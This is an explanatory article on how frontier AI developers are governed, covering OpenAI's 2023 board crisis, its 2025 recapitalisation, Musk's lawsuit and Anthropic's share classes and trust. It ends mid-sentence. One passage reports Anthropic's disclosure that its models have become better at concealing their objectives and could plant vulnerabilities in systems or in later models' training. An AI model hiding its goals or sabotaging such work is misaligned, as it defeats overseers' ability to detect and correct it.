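# Internal governance, dissent and mission commitment at frontier AI developers

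## What are the frontier AI developers, and how is such a company governed?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Few companies do this, because training one takes enormous amounts of money and computing hardware. Several of them say they exist to make the technology safe or beneficial, and some have adopted unusual legal structures to hold themselves to that aim. Their internal governance determines who appoints the people in charge, who can stop a model's release, and what happens to an employee who thinks the company is making a mistake.

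OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Ebrahim found this wording, which differs from earlier versions, in a tax filing from late 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in 2025 that it would pursue "personal superintelligence"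 for everyone, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, set out to understand the universe. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and the leaders of all three have named AGI as a goal.

A statement of purpose does little on its own to constrain a company. Its effect depends on the company's legal form and on who picks the directors.

### Directors, officers and controlling shareholders

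OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so that state's company law matters most here. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five can meet and three can pass a motion. The board can also delegate much of its authority to a committee of as few as one director.

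Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day. The board usually hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. The officers decide most other things, including much of what reaches the board. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. This rule is sensible because directors meet only a few times a year, but when they rely on these reports, most of what they know about a model's dangers comes from management.

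Shareholders (Delaware's term is stockholders) elect the directors and vote on fundamental changes such as mergers. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest treat a shareholder as controlling if it has

- more than half of the votes in the election of directors,
- the right to choose a majority of the board, or
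- at least a third of the votes, together with enough managerial authority to give it the same power as a majority holder.

None of these tests measures how much money the shareholder has invested. Control gives a shareholder only indirect power over whether the company trains or releases a model. The shareholder can replace the directors who make that decision or who appoint the officers who make it.

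### The legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, the directors work for the shareholders. The Delaware judge Cook (2026) restated the rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. An AI company in this form can still spend heavily on safety, as long as its directors believe the spending will eventually pay off, for instance by preventing an accident that would ruin the business.

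A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board members cannot take a share of its earnings. State attorneys general supervise its use of charitable assets, but it may own a business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and reorganised in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the for-profit company and appoints its board. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the academics Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg point out that a nonprofit parent can serve its mission by governing the business so that the business itself carries out the mission, or by letting the business pursue profit and giving the proceeds to charity. They argue that OpenAI has moved towards the second approach.

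Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Delaware created this type of for-profit company in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. It does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board can cite the balancing duty to defend either giving up revenue for safety or accepting more risk to stay in business.

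Every two years the company must also give its stockholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of the results. Delaware's statute doesn't require the company to publish this statement unless its charter or bylaws do, although Ebrahim describes an annual report that also goes to the public. The status is also easier to give up than it once was, because Delaware stopped requiring a stockholder supermajority for such conversions in 2020, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

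Either for-profit form can issue shares with unequal votes. A charter may create one class of shares with many votes each, another with none, and a third that only elects certain directors. Alphabet and Meta both have a class with ten votes per share. At Anthropic, a class of shares with no economic rights elects a majority of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, holds that class. A single share of another class, also without economic rights, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. When a class elects its own directors, outside investors cannot vote them out without cause, because Delaware law reserves that power to the class.

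A shareholder's control of a company can therefore be much greater or smaller than its stake. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake in the company, but by Ebrahim's account it appoints every member of the board, and under Delaware's test the right to choose even a majority of the directors amounts to control. So Ebrahim seems mistaken in writing that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

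### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose?

Very few people can sue to enforce the balancing rule. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people whom the stated benefit concerns, so a member of the public who believes that an AI company has betrayed its purpose has no claim under the rule. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million. Ebrahim put OpenAI, which was privately held, at over $500 billion in early 2026, so plaintiffs would have needed shares worth over $10 billion. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 prospectus that it had applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which would put the threshold within reach of an ordinary investment fund.

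Even if plaintiffs meet the threshold, the law deems directors to have done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to strike a balance are not treated as acting in bad faith under the rules that shield them from paying damages.

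Courts have rarely ruled on any of this. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, three partners at a law firm named on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that Cook's decision of July 2026 was the first to address the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. Gibson Dunn is a little more cautious, writing that the statute had previously generated "little case law".

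The company in the case, MPower, lends to international students. Early in 2025 it was short of cash, and two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered new financing on terms that let them convert old debt into shares. The deal would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The company's lawyer and chief executive had recommended a vote, and holders of more than half the stock asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

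Stockholders sued over the dilution of their shares, and Cook dismissed the case. Cook held that the ordinary rule requiring directors who sell control to get the best price could not bind a board with a duty to balance stockholders' interests with others, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged facts that would defeat the statutory defence. They had challenged the committee's search for other financing, which affected their own money, but not what the committee knew about borrowers or the company's educational purpose. Cook ruled before any evidence was gathered, relied partly on points the plaintiffs had conceded, and left open whether courts should examine such sales more strictly. The leading case on these duties is a dispute among investors about money, and it did not test what would happen if a stockholder accused an AI company of neglecting its mission.

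### Why governance matters more here

The developers describe their own technology as a possible cause of catastrophe. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic has since given investors a similar warning in its prospectus, which refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

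The significance of the prospectus is debatable. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Length is weak evidence, since companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid something. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought the document played the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what its makers intend, as a routine difficulty.

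Outsiders also cannot see much of this activity, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved in that work could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Insurers act as a check on many dangerous industries, but they may be of little help here, because Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. Much therefore depends on whether the developer's own staff notice a problem and whether anyone with authority listens to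 them.

Developers publish two kinds of document relevant to their governance. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is a report released with a model that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers write their own system cards, though some include results from outside testers.

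### Exit, voice and loyalty

An employee who thinks the company has gone wrong can leave or argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on how members respond to decline in firms, organisations and states. Exit ends the employee's own part in what the company does, and it may alert the leaders that something is wrong. Voice means trying to persuade the leaders to change, which is often harder and more stressful than leaving, according to Tufts University's short summary of the argument, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. Voice also gives leaders more information than an unexplained departure, because a complaint comes with reasons.

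Exit and voice affect each other. Hirschman's example is a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, so the school loses the people who could have explained what was wrong with it. The same could happen at an AI developer if the employees most worried about safety are the first to leave, and an absence of complaints afterwards would not mean that all was well. But exit can also provoke voice. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration helped prompt people who wanted to stay to protest. Employees can also combine the two by publishing their resignation letters.

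In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is an attachment that makes leaving harder and so keeps people in place long enough to argue. Later scholars found that this fits customers better than employees. Managers may see criticism as disloyalty, which may lead a loyal employee to keep quiet, so some researchers add another response, in which the employee knows about the problem but stays and says nothing. At a company with a declared mission, an employee may also be more loyal to the mission than to the employer. Such a person might stay because rival developers look worse, or leave because the company seems to have drifted from its mission.

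### The kinds of public evidence

Outsiders who want to know how these companies behave can draw on:

- charters, prospectuses, nonprofit tax filings and agreements with attorneys general
- court opinions, sworn testimony and internal messages that come out in lawsuits
- the developers' own safety frameworks, system cards, policies and accounts of incidents
- employment contracts and other internal papers that staff leak or companies release
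- resignation statements, open letters, interviews and complaints to regulators by current and former employees
- news reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources
- findings by outside evaluators to whom a developer has given access
- staff surveys, workplace reviews and counts of departures

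## Who controls OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, legally controls OpenAI because it alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's board has openly used its power against OpenAI's chief executive only once, when it fired him in November 2023, and it agreed to reinstate him within five days. Scholars, regulators and campaigners disagree about how much control the Foundation has in practice.

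### The nonprofit and its capped-profit subsidiary

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to the charitable mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Musk contributed $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in 2018.

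In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and still had a duty to put the mission first, and investors had no right to appoint directors. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond those caps would go to the nonprofit. According to Ebrahim, Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial $1 billion investment. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, even after its total investment passed $13 billion. The Decoder puts Microsoft's reported claim on profits at roughly 49%.

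The nonprofit's own stake was reportedly only about 2% in 2023, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by a former OpenAI employee and three advocates who had campaigned against the company's plans. But the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps. Microsoft's licence also excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could keep such a system off the market. The directors therefore had full legal authority over a business that depended on outside funding.

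### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their public statement said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

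Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to explain themselves or bring Altman back. The directors did neither, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software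 company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

#### Why the decision did not hold

The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for the person it chose. California law doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff were free to leave together. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money. It also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella said publicly that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared.

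This combination undermined the board's position. If the directors had held firm, most of the researchers might have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That position might make sense if destroying the company would stop or slow dangerous work, but it makes much less sense if the work would move to Microsoft.

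A pending sale of employee shares, which reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, also weakened the board, because many employees stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. Outsiders can't tell how many signed the employee letter out of loyalty to Altman, for money, or because their colleagues had. The directors had also failed to secure support from Microsoft or senior managers, and they never gave the staff evidence that might have changed their minds. In Hirschman's terms, the employees made their voice effective by threatening a mass exit.

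#### What the directors later said

Toner gave the former directors' fullest explanation of the dismissal in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Taylor, by then chair of the board, replied that an outside review had already examined the dismissal.

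In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors at their request. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the supporting material came from Murati. Sutskever also testified that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and that the inexperienced board had rushed the process.

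Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that when the case reached trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Sworn testimony carries more weight than an interview because witnesses can be cross-examined and face penalties for lying. But the former directors were also defending a decision that had damaged their reputations, and no court has ruled on whether their account is true.

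#### The outside review

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings, without the underlying evidence. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board when the summary was published.

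Gioino writes that the directors reportedly acted partly over safety concerns. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors depend on officers for most of what they know, so a board cannot oversee safety once it stops believing its chief executive, even if it does not object to any particular product. Toner's complaint about the safety processes was of this kind. The published summary is too short to show whether the investigators examined that complaint or what they concluded about it. The summary also came from a company whose chief executive was the subject of the review, and the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back.

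### The 2025 recapitalisation

The dismissal set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. Investors had a strong interest in the outcome. Ebrahim reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in a late 2024 funding round would become debt unless the company turned into a more conventional business without profit caps.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control and left it to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. The company completed the restructuring under the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

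OpenAI removed the profit caps, and investors, employees and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now hold ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and that these rights no longer exclude AGI.

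The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public. The company's directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others, except where the attorneys general secured a stricter rule.

#### What the attorneys general required

The two states imposed similar conditions. The more detailed set is in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI and the state both signed. Its main terms are:

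- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit purpose, sell itself or its main assets, or, with narrow exceptions, create shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security the company's directors may consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt a release.
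- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management. The company's own board decides who qualifies.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must sit on the Foundation's board alone.
- The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the last word if they disagree about what it needs.
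- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or any weakening of its right to appoint directors.

Senior company staff must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes, and either side can take disputes to court in San Francisco. These terms partly fill the enforcement gap left by the public benefit form, because an attorney general can act without owning shares. California gets time to go to court before the Foundation consents to a major change, but it has no express veto. The state relied on information from OpenAI when it decided not to object, and it made that decision conditional on the information being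 accurate.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is limited to safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

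#### Can investors remove a director?

OpenAI's charter departs from Delaware's default rule, which would stop shareholders other than the Foundation from voting out its appointees without cause. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Investors' power to remove directors was hard to use given the stakes at closing. The Foundation held 26%, so reaching two-thirds without its support would have taken about nine-tenths of all the other shares. Microsoft would have had to join in, since the remaining holders had only 47%. Removal would become easier if new share sales diluted the Foundation's stake. Even after a successful vote, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors couldn't install their own directors.

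#### How far the two boards overlap

After Summers resigned in November 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano only to its own board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research nonprofit. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he recuses himself from matters concerning OpenAI. The Foundation now has eleven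 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, calls it the bare minimum. It did meet one of the tests Not For Private Gain had set in 2025, adding a new, independent director with relevant expertise. But OpenAI had said at the recapitalisation that an existing Foundation director would move to serve only on the Foundation's board. It recruited someone new instead, and so avoided taking anyone off the company's board.

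In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. His appointment shows that the Foundation was willing to choose someone with serious worries about the technology, but he is one of eleven members of its board and has no vote on the company's board.

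### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business for their own benefit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The suit put $134 billion at stake. He also accused Microsoft of aiding Altman and Brockman with its $10 billion investment in 2023.

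The trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal, he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft.

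The court decided only that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form covered only the time limits (The Decoder, 2026), so the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission or whether its leaders had enriched themselves improperly. The dispute over Altman's candour in 2023 was not before them.

The verdict supports neither side's public claims about the case. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's accusations to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal. Musk insisted that anyone following the case could see that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought he might struggle to win, because when the time limit expired is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for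 the jury's answer. If he won the appeal, a court would still have to decide the underlying accusations.

The case matters mainly for the documents and testimony it made public. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about a journal entry from OpenAI's early years in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry shows that Brockman saw an ethical problem at the time, but not what OpenAI had promised Musk. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions.

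Other documents cover the directors' outside investments. Based on these, *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. One is the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Brockman and D'Angelo also own shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

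Such holdings are lawful if directors disclose them and stay out of the relevant decisions. The review also comes from committed opponents of the restructuring. But OpenAI lists both D'Angelo and Taylor as independent directors, and its board decides who counts as independent, which weakens the requirement for an independent majority. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that a congressional committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings.

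### Has the nonprofit gained or lost?

OpenAI argues that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and became rich. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chair argues that commercial success now directly supports the mission, because the Foundation's shares rise in value with the company and will pay for charitable work. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

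The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with assets of about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This wealth was on paper, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in grants in 2025.

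Whether this exchange was fair depends on what the nonprofit gave up. Its new 26% stake is far larger than the old 2%, but the old terms also entitled it to all profits above the caps. As a rough calculation, suppose the nonprofit would have received 2% of profits up to the caps and everything beyond them. Ignoring the warrant, the old terms would have paid it more once lifetime profits passed about 1.3 times the total of the caps. The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but could be much worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as a company that builds AGI might.

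For this reason, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI points to the warrant as compensation. It has not published the warrant's full terms or the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot determine whether the deal was fair.

The dispute over control is harder to resolve. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the board's attempt to do roughly that in November 2023, though its failure supports his conclusion better than the reason he gave. Ebrahim asks how directors who sit on both boards can oversee themselves. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is sceptical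 of such mission guardians in general, told Gioino that the current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 but are unlikely to do anything drastic soon. According to Gioino's article, Altman himself chose the current board.

Even so, the Foundation's powers clearly make it very difficult for investors to take over the company. This protects the mission from investors if the directors put the mission first, but, as Not For Private Gain points out, if the directors are mainly loyal to the company, it protects them and the management they support. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile bid from Musk.

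The recapitalisation also gave the Foundation's board more to lose from a confrontation than the directors had in 2023. If the board dismissed Altman today, employees could still leave, and they now own shares with no cap on their value. A dismissal would also put at risk the shares that make up nearly all of the Foundation's own wealth. The warrant adds to this pressure by rewarding rapid growth, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias decisions about releasing models. Eldar and Ørberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, note that few clear legal rules govern how the Foundation should weigh safe development against income. The directors have formal power to put the mission first, comparable to that of the 2023 directors, but most of them also sit on the company's board.

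### Plans to list shares

In June 2026, OpenAI, which investors then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. It said it had not chosen a date and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

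By September Altman was giving a different reason. He ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work that safety, alignment and cooperation with governments would require, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Both motives may be genuine, but if the June report is right, OpenAI was already considering a delay for financial reasons.

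After a listing, OpenAI would still need the Foundation's approval to issue shares that vote on directors, so a listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Shareholders could sue more easily over the balancing duty, because the $2 million threshold for listed companies would apply. Public investors may also pay less for shares with so little power. Fried expects that if they do, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. California would have to consent in writing before OpenAI could end the agreement.

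## Who controls Anthropic?

Two groups share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Other shareholders can outvote the founders only if the founders disagree among themselves.

The trust dates from 2023. Anthropic did not ask its shareholders to approve the founders' voting rights until September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. In the public share sale, which closed on 20 November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $94 billion in total.

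### The five classes of shares

A prospectus exists to inform investors, but Anthropic's is also the fullest public description of how the company governs itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft from the week of the sale, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
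| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing more Class A shares does not increase their influence, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many other shares exist.

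Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, whose votes come on top of the 50.1%. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. By those figures, the company had roughly 17 billion shares before the sale, and the seven founders together owned about a tenth of it.

The holders of Class N shares include Amazon and Google, which both sell computing power to Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. Neither can use its Class N shares to vote on who runs the company, but a supplier can apply pressure in other ways, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. If Amazon or Google sold its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, and the buyer could use them to vote on who runs the company.

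*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Class E gives employees a vote on certain protections in the company's governance. In its October draft, Anthropic planned to authorise this class after the sale was complete. By November it planned to do so just before completion, so the class would exist before the new shareholders arrived.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual in combining founder control with a trust that chooses most of the board.

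### How the founders vote, and when their control ends

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose initial members are the seven founders. They include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. The other five are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. With all seven still members, any four can direct the share's votes.

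If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes, which make up 50.1% of the total, generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal has 60% support overall. The Class A shareholders therefore decide the matter, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

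The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would require five of the seven to leave. With three left, two would make a majority and could control more than half of the general votes.

The founders can keep control of Anthropic after parting with most of their shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies trusting them with this much power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report).

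After the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Companies once widely used this structure to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one election to replace most of the directors. Most large American companies now elect every director annually.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust and its special class of shares when it closed a funding round in 2023. Anthropic wrote that the design was meant to give directors the right incentives when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust has places for five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its power over the board grew in stages, from a minority of seats to a majority.

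*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the company's directors vote on who joins, at least under the rules Anthropic has described publicly.

Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five trustees. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left the trust in December 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. The trust did not announce a new trustee until mid-2025.

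The other current trustees are

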